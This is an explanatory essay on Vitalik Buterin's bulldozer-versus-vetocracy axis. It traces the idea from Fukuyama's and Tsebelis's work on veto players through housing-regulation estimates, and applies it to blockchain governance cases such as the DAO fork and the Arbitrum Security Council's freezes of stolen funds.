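# Vitalik Buterin's bulldozer versus vetocracy axis

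## Vetocracy before Buterin: Fukuyama's term and the complaint that nothing gets built

Vitalik Buterin is a Russian-Canadian programmer who, according to the biography in his essay collection *Proof of Stake*, helped found *Bitcoin Magazine* in 2011 and launched Ethereum three years later. Ethereum was the world's second most valuable blockchain when Roberts (2023) profiled Buterin for *Fortune*. A blockchain is a shared record, of payments for instance, that many independent computers keep consistent by following the same rules, so no company or government holds the master copy. In December 2021 Buterin proposed an axis for sorting political systems and opinions, running from "bulldozer", where a single actor can do disruptive things without permission, to "vetocracy", where many actors can each block such actions.

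The word vetocracy comes from the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who had used it to criticize the US government for a decade before Buterin took it up.

### Fukuyama's complaint

The word "vetocracy" was in print by 22 November 2011, when Fukuyama (2011) wrote in the *Financial Times*, in *Oh for a democratic dictatorship and not a vetocracy*, that America's checks and balances had "metastasised". A congressional "supercommittee" had just failed to agree on a plan to cut the deficit. Fukuyama compared Washington with London, where the chancellor of the exchequer writes a budget and Parliament passes it a week or two later with little change. An American president's budget is little more than a proposal, and all 535 members of Congress can hold out for concessions. The Senate had also added obstacles that the constitution does not require. Any one of 100 senators could place an anonymous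 hold on an appointment, and such holds were then delaying the appointment of a new ambassador to Russia, in one case reportedly because a senator wanted a federal facility built in his state.

The following April, the columnist Friedman (2012) adopted the word in the *New York Times* and asked whether a government built to stop anyone from gathering too much power had become one where nobody could gather enough to make important decisions.

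Fukuyama summarised the theory behind this in a 2014 talk at the Carnegie Council. He argued that a modern liberal democracy needs a state, the rule of law and democratic accountability. The state uses its power to keep the peace, enforce laws and provide services such as schools. A modern state also treats citizens impersonally rather than favouring the ruler's friends and family. The rule of law binds the powerful, including presidents. Accountability, mostly through elections, makes the government serve the whole population. The state accumulates power while law and elections restrain it, so a country can easily have too much of one and too little of the other. On Fukuyama's account, China has a very strong state with no real rule of law and no accountability. Afghanistan had just held an election in 2014 but had very little state.

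Fukuyama argues that the United States restrains its government too much relative to the state's capacity. In *America in decay*, a 2014 essay adapted from his book *Political Order and Political Decay*, he traces this to the order in which its institutions developed. English common law came first, then democracy, and a professional civil service only from the 1880s, in a political culture that already distrusted executive power. The constitution also duplicates powers across branches and levels of government. For example, federal, state and local authorities may all have jurisdiction over toxic waste, and each can obstruct the others.

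Later changes added obstacles to this old design. In the 1960s and 1970s Congress passed more than two dozen major laws on civil rights, the environment and safety, but it widened the right to sue instead of giving agencies clear authority to enforce the laws. Private enforcement cases rose from under 100 a year in the late 1960s to over 22,000 by the late 1990s. Lobbying grew too, from 175 firms with registered lobbyists in 1971 to roughly 2,500 ten years later, and a lobby too weak to shape a whole law can often still protect the provisions that affect it. The two parties also moved apart ideologically and became evenly matched, so checks that used to moderate a dominant party now produced gridlock.

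Fukuyama uses his theory of political decay to explain why nobody fixes this. He argues that people cling to rules and beliefs after the conditions that justified them have gone, and that insiders defend arrangements that benefit them. Distrust makes the problem worse in the United States. Citizens who distrust the executive demand more legal checks on it, the checks make it perform badly, and the bad performance confirms their distrust. Fukuyama expected the decay to continue until there was some external shock.

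The clearest example in the essay is the dredging of Oakland Harbor in California, which Fukuyama takes from the legal scholar Robert Kagan. In the 1970s the port began planning to dredge the harbor for a new class of larger container ships. The plan needed approval from at least four federal agencies, including the Army Corps of Engineers and the Environmental Protection Agency, and from their state counterparts. Opponents challenged in court one plan after another for disposing of the toxic material that dredging would bring up, and each new plan added delay and expense. The Environmental Protection Agency responded to the lawsuits by retreating and taking no action. A final plan emerged in 1994, at many times the original estimate, while Rotterdam completed a comparable expansion in a fraction of the time.

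The harbor case illustrates vetocracy well because Fukuyama names no body that ever decided against deepening the harbor. But he doesn't say where the toxic material would have gone under the first plan, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay was unnecessary.

Fukuyama's main example, the US Forest Service, only partly supports his argument. Its first leader, Gifford Pinchot, won it freedom from routine interference by Congress, and scholars came to treat its early decades as a model of good administration. It later lost that freedom to contradictory mandates and the courts, and litigation over the spotted owl halted logging on federal land in the Pacific Northwest in the early 1990s. But the service's biggest mistake began in those early decades, when it was confident and few outsiders were in a position to stop it. After a fire in 1910 burned some three million acres and killed at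 least 85 people, it turned increasingly to suppressing wildfires. Public outcry pushed it that way, but its experts also misunderstood the forests, many of which need periodic fires. Dry undergrowth built up for decades, and later fires grew larger.

Fukuyama calls vetocracy "only half the story" of American government, because Congress also delegates enormous powers to the military, the intelligence agencies and the Federal Reserve. In the autumn of 2008, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury made decisions overnight that moved trillions of dollars. Where a government sits between acting and blocking depends a good deal on which activity one looks at.

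### What an extra veto does

Political scientists had a more neutral vocabulary for this well before 2011, and George Tsebelis is the central figure in that work. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines a veto player as "an individual or collective actor whose agreement is required for a policy decision". A parliament can be a veto player, and so can a party that a governing coalition needs. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) counts the House, the Senate and the president as the veto players for ordinary American legislation, though two-thirds of both chambers can override the president.

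Tsebelis's main result is that adding a veto player can never make the status quo easier to change. He uses the term "winset" for the set of proposals that every required player prefers to the status quo. A new veto player can remove proposals from the winset but cannot add any, because the existing players would still reject anything outside it.

Suppose a programme's budget stands at 50, and each actor prefers whichever of two figures is closer to its ideal. The House wants 80, so it prefers anything between 50 and 110 to the present budget. The Senate wants 60, so it prefers anything between 50 and 70.

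| Who must agree | Budgets that could replace 50 |
|---|---|
| House alone | between 50 and 110 |
| House and Senate | between 50 and 70 |
| House, Senate and a president who wants 70 | between 50 and 70 |
| House, Senate and a president who wants 40 | none |

The veto of the president who wants 70 makes no difference, because any figure that suits both chambers also suits the president. Tsebelis says the other players have "absorbed" such a player. The president who wants 40 freezes the budget completely. So it isn't enough to count veto points, as complaints about vetocracy often do, because the distance between the veto holders' preferences matters too. This is good support for Fukuyama's claim that polarisation made old institutions newly paralysing.

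Tsebelis offers a contrasting case from Europe. For years, any member government could in practice block a measure in the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union. The Single European Act brought in qualified-majority voting in 1987, and within five years the members had introduced hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed the single market. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the voting change helped, because the governments that signed the treaty presumably already wanted a single market.

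The theory differs from Fukuyama's account on two points. In 2011 he blamed the American vetoes for a "permanent bias towards deficits". *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) argues that many veto players preserve whatever a country is used to, which means high deficits in Italy and low ones in Switzerland. Fukuyama also lists activist courts among the causes of paralysis, while Tsebelis treats them largely as an effect, because judges and officials make policy when legislators cannot change the law. Both could be true, but the remedies differ. If Tsebelis is right, curbing the courts while leaving Congress as it is would remove one of the few ways policy still changes.

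Tsebelis also declines to say whether vetoes are bad. People who dislike the status quo want a system that can change it quickly, and people who like it want one that can't. He thought this was almost a tautology and was surprised how often people ignored it.

### "It's time to build"

In 2020 the argument moved from political science to the technology industry. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay that blamed America's shortages of tests, ventilators and even cotton swabs on a "widespread inability to build". He made the same complaint about housing, education, factories and transport, and called on Americans to start building.

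The journalist Ezra Klein replied in *Vox* that people already wanted to build. In almost 20 years of covering Congress, he had seen many plans for universal pre-school, clean energy and infrastructure fail to pass. He borrowed Fukuyama's term to argue that too many actors can veto what gets built, in federal, state and local government and even in private companies.

Early in 2021 the blogger Scott Alexander asked what the right balance between acting and blocking would be, and he quotes the exchange in Astral Codex Ten's *Ezra Klein On Vetocracy*. He called this "E/I balance", a neuroscience term for the ratio of excitation to inhibition in the brain. He was sympathetic to Klein but had several doubts, including whether Klein had conflated vetocracy with party polarisation, since plenty of local opposition to new housing has nothing to do with Democrats and Republicans. To reconcile the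 two ideas, he guessed that a rule like the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators hold up a bill, can be almost harmless for decades until polarisation gives politicians a reason to use it.

He also wanted to know why vetoes accumulate. Klein's history starts with planners like Robert Moses, who devised grand projects in New York without consulting the people affected and, in Alexander's words, would "bulldoze over anything that stood in their way". Citizens had good reason to want a way to stop them. But each new safeguard tends to stay, and Alexander suggests this is because of how blame works. Everybody heard about Solyndra, the solar company that failed after the Obama administration funded it, but nobody hears about a company that would have succeeded with public money and never got any. Officials therefore get almost no blame for blocking a good project, so the number of veto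 points rises and rarely falls.

This explanation seems stronger than Klein's, since it covers city councils and companies as well as Congress. It also makes reform look harder, because a politician who removed a veto point would take the blame for the next disaster and get little credit for what others built. Alexander added that removing it "might be actually bad", because some of these structures prevent abuses. He mentioned a solution from cryptocurrency, to "create structures which it's impossible for anyone, including the creator, to change", but thought it pretty drastic.

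### In defence of the veto

The case for vetoes is much older than the complaint. James Madison wanted two dissimilar chambers because "sinister combinations" would then have a harder time capturing both. Montesquieu, whom Tsebelis also cites, argued more openly that a second chamber would protect people of birth, wealth or honours, who would otherwise find most decisions going against them. Vetoes can also protect people without those advantages. *America in decay* concedes that wider access to the courts gave power to groups that had been shut out, beginning with African Americans, at a time when segregationists could block change in Congress. Lawsuits let these groups get around that veto, and also gave them a way to block others.

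Economists offer a different defence, that people invest more readily when they trust the government not to rewrite the rules. Witold Henisz, whom Tsebelis cites, found higher growth and investment where the political system made the rules hard to change.

Donald Trump's presidencies have made the defence more pressing. During his first term, *The American Interest*, a magazine that Fukuyama chaired, credited checks and balances with turning back some of Trump's worst instincts but insisted that vetocracy remained a long-run problem. In his second term, presidential power has grown at the expense of the other branches, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw clear signs that the United States was following countries whose elected leaders had dismantled democracy step by step. In an interview with Gultasli (*Professor Galston*), William Galston of the Brookings Institution argues that federalism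 is slowing that shift. The same division of authority that delayed work on Oakland Harbor also means that a president has to contend with fifty state governments.

Fukuyama still stands by his diagnosis. On an August 2026 panel, recorded in The UnPopulist's *Authoritarianism With American Characteristics*, he rejected the conservative picture of an out-of-control "deep state" and said that American bureaucrats are "over-controlled". In October he discussed with Bauer (2026), in *Francis Fukuyama Reflects on His Career and the Challenges Facing Liberal Democracy*, how excessive procedure hampers the government and drives voters towards populists. He thinks the years after Trump may bring civil service and permitting reforms that were not achievable before.

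Fukuyama's emphasis has changed, though. The subtitle of his November interview with Dalmia (2026), *End of History Doesn't Mean Civil Rights Gains Can't Be Lost*, describes Trump as "repatrimonializing the state", or turning it back into something the ruler runs for the benefit of insiders. Fukuyama used the same term in 2014 for what lobbyists were doing. In his scheme, officials can be over-controlled while the president is under-controlled, because a president who ignores the law and rewards friends does nothing to create the impersonal, competent state Fukuyama thinks America lacks. *America in decay* describes how the first problem can lead to the second. Latin American countries with gridlocked legislatures have often given their presidents emergency powers to get around the gridlock, and this has often led to "other kinds of abuses".

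## The December 2021 essay: one axis for who may act and who may block

Fukuyama and Klein complained mainly about governments that cannot finish what they start. In *The bulldozer vs. vetocracy political axis*, Buterin (2021) turned their complaint into a scale for classifying any group of people, including companies, charities and online communities. At the bulldozer end, single actors can do important but risky things without asking permission, while at the vetocracy end, many actors must each consent to anything disruptive or controversial.

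Buterin links to four pieces of political writing: a 2016 *Vox* page, Klein's reply to Andreessen, Scott Alexander's post about Klein, and a 2019 *Politico* article on New York's Penn Station. He never names Fukuyama in the text, but the *Vox* page's address includes Fukuyama's and Klein's names. In a links post preserved on the *Vitalik* page of the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki, Alexander called the axis "a really good crystallization" of an idea that bloggers had been circling for some time.

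### How the axis differs from the older ones

People often plot political opinions on two scales, left versus right and authoritarian versus libertarian. Buterin thinks both are gross oversimplifications, but that crude scales are still useful because nobody can hold an accurate model of humanity in their head. He offers his own as another crude scale.

The authoritarian–libertarian scale measures how far a government controls individuals, while Buterin's measures how many others must agree before anyone, whether a ministry or a private person, can act. Either end of his scale can therefore be combined with any position on the older scales. To tell the combinations apart, Buterin asks whether the government in an authoritarian system is more likely to fail by doing bad things or by preventing good ones, and he asks the same about private actors in a libertarian system.

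The following examples are not Buterin's. A government that demolishes a neighbourhood for a motorway is an authoritarian bulldozer, and a government that makes a shopkeeper collect permits from nine offices is an authoritarian vetocracy. A company that releases an untested product is a libertarian bulldozer. Landowners who each refuse to sell a strip of land for a railway produce a libertarian vetocracy. On the left, one socialist might want the state to take over land and build on it at once, while another might want every tenants' group to have a say first.

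Buterin finds the axis especially useful for organisations other than governments. People can leave a company or an online platform more easily than a country, so it is hard to say whether a strict company or platform is authoritarian. It is usually easier to see whether its managers can change the rules on their own.

His definition and his test can give different results, though. Suppose one censor decides which books people may publish and rejects nearly all of them. This is vetocracy by his test, because the censor fails by preventing good things, but not by his definition, because a publisher needs only one person's consent. A cautious person with sole authority can block as much as many veto holders can, and removing veto points would not help.

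### Five judges

A small calculation, which is not in the essay, makes the test more precise. In it, five judges independently assess each proposed project. Each judge has a 90% chance of approving a good project and a 10% chance of approving a bad one. The number of approvals a project needs determines where the system falls on the axis.

| Approvals needed | Bad projects that go ahead | Good projects lost |
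|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone may act) | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 (majority) | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 (anyone may block) | 0.001% | 41% |

The chance that all five judges reject a bad project is 0.9⁵, or 59%. In the other 41% of cases, at least one judge approves it, which is enough for it to go ahead if anyone may act. The same arithmetic explains why a unanimity rule blocks 41% of good projects.

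The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If good and bad proposals are equally common, requiring four approvals instead of three is worthwhile only when approving a bad proposal does more than nine times as much harm as blocking a good one. To justify requiring five instead of four, the harm must be more than 729 times as great. A proposal to launch a nuclear weapon might meet that standard, but one to build an apartment building probably wouldn't.

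*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies the top row of the table. In the paper, several agents all want only the common good, and each can start a project that affects all the others. If each acts on personal judgment, the project goes ahead more often than it should. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the agent who acts is often the one who most underestimated the harm. The EA Forum's entry on the curse gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example, and suggests that people in this position should deliberate together, decide as a group or defer to the others.

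The curse gets worse as the group grows. With twenty judges of the same quality, at least one would approve a bad project 88% of the time. But if all twenty had to approve, they would reject a good project 88% of the time, so the arithmetic doesn't support giving everyone a veto. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that past experience does not clearly support their principle of conformity.

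One possible reason is that real judges make the same mistakes. If all five rely on the same faulty report, they behave like a single judge, and every rule in the table lets through 10% of bad projects and loses 10% of good ones. Suppose they share one verdict half the time and judge independently otherwise. Unanimity then lets through about 5% of bad projects instead of one in 100,000, and it still loses about 25% of good ones. Extra vetoes add much less protection when their holders think alike. A good but unfashionable idea may then get tried only if a lone dissenter can act without permission.

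Judges can also be selfish. If one of the five always blocks because the project would cost them money, a unanimity rule stops every project. A majority rule still works fairly well, losing about 5% of good projects. A judge who always approves because they stand to profit lets every bad project through wherever one approval is enough.

The model also shows that "bulldozer" is ambiguous. Buterin's axis puts a society where anyone may act at the same end as one where a ruler decides everything, because a single actor can act without permission in both. But the two societies make quite different mistakes. A ruler with the judgment of one of these five would let through 10% of bad projects and lose 10% of good ones. If anyone may act, 41% of bad projects go ahead and almost no good ones are lost.

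### The 36% figure

Buterin's main political example is housing. He argues that housing restrictions are a case of too little freedom, because they stop people building on their own land. He says they prevent a 36% rise in GDP. He is responding to people who think America is falling behind because individuals use their freedom to obstruct necessary reforms.

The number almost certainly goes back to *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation* (Hsieh and Moretti, 2019), which estimated that such restrictions "lowered aggregate US growth by 36 percent" from 1964 to 2009. Differences in average wages between American cities grew over that period, even after adjusting for workers' characteristics. If someone would produce more in San Francisco than elsewhere, the country loses output when house prices keep them out.

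Hsieh and Moretti built a model of 220 metropolitan areas to measure the loss. In its simplest version, a worker's well-being in a city is

V = WZ / P^β

where W is the wage, Z is the value of local amenities, P is the price of housing and β is the share of spending that goes on housing. The price depends on the number of workers, L:

P = P̄L^γ

Here P̄ is the part of the price that does not depend on how many people work in the city. Strict building rules make γ larger, so each new worker raises the price more. When such a city becomes more productive, higher housing costs cancel out the higher wages before many people move there. The economists then asked what would have happened if New York, San Jose and San Francisco had regulated housing like the median American city.

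Hsieh and Moretti produced results under two assumptions about workers, and the published results contained an error. The economist Bryan Caplan explained the error in *Hsieh-Moretti on Housing Regulation*, published on Bet On It, and Hsieh and Moretti confirmed that he was right.

| Assumption about workers | Rise in annual growth rate | Published rise in 2009 GDP | Caplan's corrected rise |
|---|---|---|---|
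| Many prefer particular cities | 36.3% | 3.7% | 14% |
| All move freely | 87% | 8.9% | 36% |

Caplan's correction is simple compounding. If workers move freely, annual growth rises from 0.795% to 1.49%. Over 45 years, that makes the economy 36% larger than it would otherwise be, so the 8.9% figure cannot be right.

The number 36 appears by coincidence in both the paper's abstract, as a change in the growth *rate*, and Caplan's correction, as a change in GDP. Caplan published the correction in April 2021 and Buterin wrote about GDP that December, so Buterin may well have had Caplan's number in mind. If so, he used the larger of the two corrected estimates, which assumes that workers have no attachment to any particular place. If he used the number from the abstract, he mistook a change in the growth rate for a change in GDP.

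Neither number is safe to rely on now. In *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation: Comment*, Greaney (2026) tried to reproduce the 3.7% result, but found that the experiment would lower output. He traced the discrepancy to errors in the code. He also found that the results changed with the unit used to count people, which should not matter. In his repaired model, relaxing the rules does raise output, but only by about a hundredth of the original amount, or a few hundredths of one percent.

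Hsieh rejects this critique, and Bet On It's *Hsieh Replies to Greaney* reprints his negative referee report on an earlier version of it. According to Market Urbanism's *An Autopsy of Hsieh & Moretti (2019)?* (2023), Hsieh argues that Greaney ignores economy-wide effects that make the choice of unit irrelevant. Market Urbanism notes that this argument does not address the alleged coding errors. Greaney has since replied, and a wiki's summary of *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation* described the dispute as unresolved in July 2026.

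Other estimates suggest a much smaller cost than Buterin's. *Research on housing as an enabler of economic growth and productivity* (2024), from New Zealand's Ministry of Housing and Urban Development, advised that it was too early to quote Hsieh and Moretti with confidence. It also reported that the economists Edward Glaeser and Joseph Gyourko put the loss at up to 2% of American GDP, while warning that such estimates leave out any benefits of zoning. Neighbours may have good reason, for example, to block a factory next to a school.

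The example still suits the axis, whatever the size of the loss. Hsieh and Moretti quote Glaeser's complaint that building in parts of the country now feels as if "every neighbor has veto rights". They add that existing homeowners have a private incentive to restrict building. In *The Economic Implications of Housing Supply* (2018), Glaeser and Gyourko likewise describe the rise in housing wealth as a transfer from buyers to a select group of sellers, mostly older people who bought before the restrictions began to limit building. These homeowners are more like the judge who always blocks than the four who try to get the answer right.

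### Are the two kinds of blocking the same?

From the housing example, Buterin concludes that individuals excessively blocking governments and governments excessively blocking individuals are two forms of the same problem. Earlier that year, Scott Alexander had asked on Astral Codex Ten why Americans aren't living in a libertarian paradise if their government can no longer do anything. He summed up the situation as "ordinary people are unfree, but don't worry, the government can't accomplish anything either". He suggested that people add vetoes to protect the vulnerable from hasty uses of power, and that they see regulating a company as serving the same purpose as suing an agency. So the government can still restrict itself and everyone else, even when it can't build anything.

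This supports Buterin's claim about where the two problems come from. The claim is less convincing as a guide to fixing them, because a property right is itself a veto. For example, a planning board that listens to the neighbours can block a landowner from putting up an apartment building. If a planned railway crosses the same land, the landowner can use their property right to block the railway.

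Suppose the railway needs land from 50 owners, and each has a 95% chance of agreeing to sell. All 50 would agree only about 8% of the time. Governments usually solve this with compulsory purchase, which weakens the owner's right to decide what happens on the land. The apartment building needs that right to be stronger. Both remedies remove vetoes, but a libertarian would welcome the one for apartments and probably resist the one for the railway. So people who agree there is too much vetocracy can still disagree about whose veto should go, and the older axis describes that disagreement better.

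Buterin also uses his axis to explain why some politicians with little respect for human rights are enthusiastic about Bitcoin, a currency with no central issuer that appeals to many libertarians. He thinks these politicians are bulldozers, with the benefits and dangers that brings, so he sees no need to decide whether they are libertarian or authoritarian. He names nobody, but Nayib Bukele, whose government made Bitcoin legal tender in El Salvador in September 2021, would be an obvious candidate.

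The bulldozer label fits a leader who imposes a new currency without waiting for banks or international lenders to agree. But it doesn't show whether the leader wants other people to have the same freedom. Someone who thinks anyone should be able to make payments without permission is a bulldozer on this axis, and so is a president who wants to govern without permission, though the two could easily become enemies.

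### Five possible syntheses

Buterin has some sympathy for vetoes too. He attributes their popularity in politics to the damage that bulldozers did in the early twentieth century, and he points out that people invest years of work in systems whose owners can change the rules overnight. Software developers complain that large platforms have destroyed start-ups by suddenly changing the interfaces the start-ups relied on. He half-jokingly calls himself another victim, because the makers of a video game once removed a favourite power from his character.

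He says that his main purpose is to describe an axis, not to defend a place on it. The essay then offers five things that a person could believe:

1. The physical world has too many vetoes and the digital world has too many bulldozers. People have no effective digital refuge from them, which may be why they need blockchains.
2. Lasting change requires someone to bulldoze the status quo and then vetoes to protect the result. There is a best rate for this, with chaos above it and stagnation below.
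3. Strong vetoes should protect a few key institutions. These give people something to depend on and also make room for the bulldozers who bring improvements.
4. The base layer of a blockchain, meaning its shared core rules, should be hard to change, while the people who run applications on top of it should have more freedom to act.
5. Better economic mechanisms, such as quadratic voting or Harberger taxes, could provide many of the benefits of both ends at a lower cost.

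A person could believe all five at once. Four of them assign bulldozers and vetoes to different places, times or institutions, so they don't give anyone a single position on the axis. In this respect, the axis describes a single decision better than it describes a person's politics. Buterin partly concedes this when he says that many movements will have vetoes on the inside and act like bulldozers towards the outside world. His own views also differ by timescale. In *Resolving Vitalik's contradictions*, polynya quotes him on wanting Ethereum to become stable in the long term while recognising that this takes a lot of coordinated change in the short term.

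The economic mechanisms are the most unusual suggestion, because they put a price on blocking. In quadratic voting, people have a budget of credits, and the cost of voting on an issue is the square of the number of votes cast, so ten votes cost a hundred credits. A determined minority can therefore gain influence on one issue by giving up influence on others. Under a Harberger tax, owners declare the value of their property, pay tax on that value, and must sell to anyone who offers that amount.

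A Harberger tax would largely solve the railway's problem. Suppose a house would sell for $500,000 and the tax is 2% a year. An owner who declares that price pays $10,000 a year and has to sell if the railway offers $500,000. An owner who wants to stay could declare $1 million, but would then pay $20,000 a year.

David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrency, ridiculed a scheme of this kind in a September 2022 attack on Buterin's social essays, because it would let anyone rich enough buy a house "out from under you". He does not discuss the bulldozer axis, but he identifies a real drawback of such schemes, since poorer owners might have to give up a veto that wealthy owners could afford to keep.

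## Blockchains and online organisations: what should be hard to change

In the 2021 essay, Buterin defends vetoes by arguing that people will invest years in a system only if its rules seem likely to last. The video game he joked about is *World of Warcraft*, whose maker, Blizzard, removed the damage from Siphon Life, a spell his warlock relied on. Blizzard needed nobody's consent, and players who disliked the change could only accept it or abandon characters they had spent years on.

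A blockchain's users are in a stronger position, because each of them can refuse a new rule by not installing it. One of Buterin's examples is Bitcoin's limit of 21 million coins. The software issues new coins on a fixed schedule, with 50 in each block of transactions at first and half as many after every 210,000 blocks. The total therefore approaches

210,000 × (50 + 25 + 12.5 + …) = 21 million

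Anyone can write a version of Bitcoin with a higher limit on the number of coins, but computers running the present version will reject the extra coins. Such a change of rules is called a hard fork, and it takes effect only for those who adopt the new software. People who bought bitcoin because it is scarce have little reason to adopt this one.

Ethereum changes more often than Bitcoin. Anyone can submit a proposal, and the developers of the programs that run the network discuss it in open meetings until they roughly agree. Buterin describes Ethereum's research as sometimes bulldozer-like and its final approval stage as fairly vetocratic, though less so than Bitcoin's.

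Ethereum's Glamsterdam upgrade shows the limits of those vetoes. It changes the price of gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. NewsBTC's *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Testnet Step Over Gas-Accounting Risks* (2026) reports that Ethereum's developers postponed a trial in November because some applications might depend on the old rules. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Schedules Glamsterdam on Hoodi Testnet for Dec. 15* (2026) reports that later that month they kept the new prices as written, despite problems across 15,000 contracts (programs stored on the blockchain), and set the trial for 15 December. The applications' developers got a delay but could not block the change. This is awkward for Buterin's argument, because they too had built on rules they expected to last, and many contracts cannot be edited after release.

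### The DAO fork and later rescue requests

The most famous exception to Ethereum's caution involved The DAO, an investment fund launched in 2016. "DAO" is short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", a group that governs shared funds or rules through software on a blockchain. A thief used a flaw in the fund's code to take about $60 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, according to cryptonewz (2025). Blockworks' *The Ethereum ‘rollback’ idea was a joke* explains that a time delay in the fund's code stopped the thief from moving the money straight away. Ethereum's developers used the delay to organise a hard fork that returned the money to investors. Some users rejected the fork and kept running the old rules, which split the network in two.

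The split shows that "veto" is an imperfect word for the power of a blockchain's users. A senator who blocks a bill blocks it for everyone. Opponents of the DAO fork could refuse it for themselves, but they couldn't stop the majority from adopting it and keeping the Ethereum name. The main deterrent to a fork is the harm a split would do, since a currency is more useful when everybody accepts the same one.

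The DAO fork reassigned the fund's money and left everybody else's transactions alone, as DL News explains. Developers call this an "irregular state change", where the state is the current record of balances and contracts. People often call the fork a rollback, but a rollback is more drastic because the operators discard every transaction after a chosen moment, including legitimate ones. The operators of Cronos, a blockchain backed by the exchange Crypto.com, did this after a $74 million theft in August 2026, discarding 11,000 blocks, or nearly two hours of history (Daodu, 2026, *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*).

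Buterin wrote in 2021 that, since the DAO fork, no proposal to rescue an application by altering Ethereum's state had succeeded. The most sympathetic request followed an accident in November 2017, when a user disabled shared code and froze more than 500,000 ether in wallets made by the company Parity. Nobody had stolen the ether, and the repair would have taken nothing from anyone else. A proposal to restore the code still divided the community and never took effect.

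Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost nearly $1.5 billion to thieves in February 2025. Its chief executive, Ben Zhou, suggested that a community vote might settle whether to reverse the theft, while the Ethereum developer Tim Beiko called a reversal "technically intractable", according to Sherwood News' *Massive Bybit hack spurs cold wallet worries and ethereum rollback debate*. Beiko's first reason, according to Traders Union, was that the thieves were already moving the money, so developers would have had to chase it from address to address. His second was that Ethereum by then had many lending services, exchanges and links to other networks, and changing one set of balances could have damaged the rest of the system.

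Nobody reversed the theft, but this is only weak support for Buterin's claim. Blockworks says that no serious person in the Ethereum community wanted a rollback, so there was hardly any proposal to reject. Beiko's objections were also largely practical, and they would carry less weight if a time delay locked up a future thief's money, as it did the money stolen from The DAO. Such a case would better test whether Ethereum's users object to these rescues in principle.

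### Who can freeze the money

Arbitrum, one of several networks built on Ethereum, processes transactions separately and records the results on Ethereum's base layer. Any nine members of its 12-member Security Council can change its core contracts immediately.

In April 2026 the council froze 30,766 ether of the $292 million stolen from a service called Kelp DAO. The frozen ether was worth about $71.1 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). According to the council's statement, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), members altered the contract that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum so that they could send an instruction in the thief's name. That instruction moved the ether to a frozen address, and the members then restored the original contract. Ethereum's own rules did not change, because Arbitrum's contracts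 already gave the council this power.

Most people who replied to the statement approved of the rescue, but several worried about the precedent. One of them, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address, and that nothing limited this power to recovering stolen money. He contrasted Arbitrum with Aave, a lending service whose voters could not adjust its settings fast enough in the same crisis, while about $8 billion was exposed. He thought neither model was wrong, but he wanted written limits on the council.

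The council acted again on 30 October, after the theft of $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. Nine of its 12 members approved moving $30 million in ether and ARB, Arbitrum's own token (Brooks, *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, 2026). Returning the money to Binance takes much longer. Binance estimated 49 days for a forum discussion, two votes and a waiting period (品傳媒, *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB*, 2026). By early December the proposal had 160.6 million ARB in favour, above the 150 million threshold (CoinLab, *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum*, 2026).

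This arrangement makes the temporary step easy and the permanent one hard, which seems sensible when a thief can empty an account in minutes. But it would be hard on an innocent person whose money the council froze by mistake, since they might need thousands of strangers to vote for its return.

Some companies can freeze money without a vote. Stablecoins are tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar, and their issuers can usually disable the tokens at a given address. According to Torpey (2026) in *Masks Off*, Tether froze more than $1.5 billion of its tokens after the Binance theft, and Circle froze more than $800 million. Torpey describes much of the industry's supposed decentralisation as theatre.

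The thief was willing to pay to escape this control. *Binance’s $6.4B hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026) describes one route in which the thief exchanged $325 million of Tether's tokens for about $285 million of ether, which no issuer can freeze, at a loss of more than 12%. At the end of October the thief still held $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer could freeze. Buterin's claim about Ethereum's base layer therefore appears to have held through 2026, though the base layer protects thieves as well as honest developers.

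### When many deciders help

The axis concerns how many people must consent to an action. In *Convex and Concave Dispositions* (2020), a year before he proposed the axis, Buterin wrote about when a compromise between two options is a good idea. He applied this convex/concave distinction to online groups in *DAOs are not corporations* (September 2022).

Suppose that V measures how well a policy turns out, and that A and B are two versions of it. The decision is concave if the halfway policy beats a coin flip between them:

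V((A + B)/2) > (V(A) + V(B))/2

If the coin flip is better, the decision is convex.

Tax rates are one of Buterin's concave examples, because the economic damage from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate. The numbers in this table come from a simple model, not from Buterin. In the model, people buy less of a product in proportion to the tax, so a rate of *t* raises *t*(1 − *t*) in revenue and does *t*²/2 in damage.

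| Policy | Revenue | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0 | 0 |
| 20% tax | 16 | 2 |
| 40% tax | 24 | 8 |
| Coin flip between no tax and 40% | 12 on average | 4 on average |

The 20% tax raises a third more than the coin flip and does half the damage.

Buterin gives travel bans in a pandemic as a convex example. A complete ban may keep a virus out, and no ban at least lets people travel, but he thinks a half-effective ban is worse than either. Suppose 100 infected people would arrive without a ban, and each has a 10% chance of starting an outbreak. At least one outbreak is almost certain. If a ban stops half of all travel, and so half of the infected arrivals, the chance is still 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. Even a ban that stops 90% leaves a 65% chance of an outbreak.

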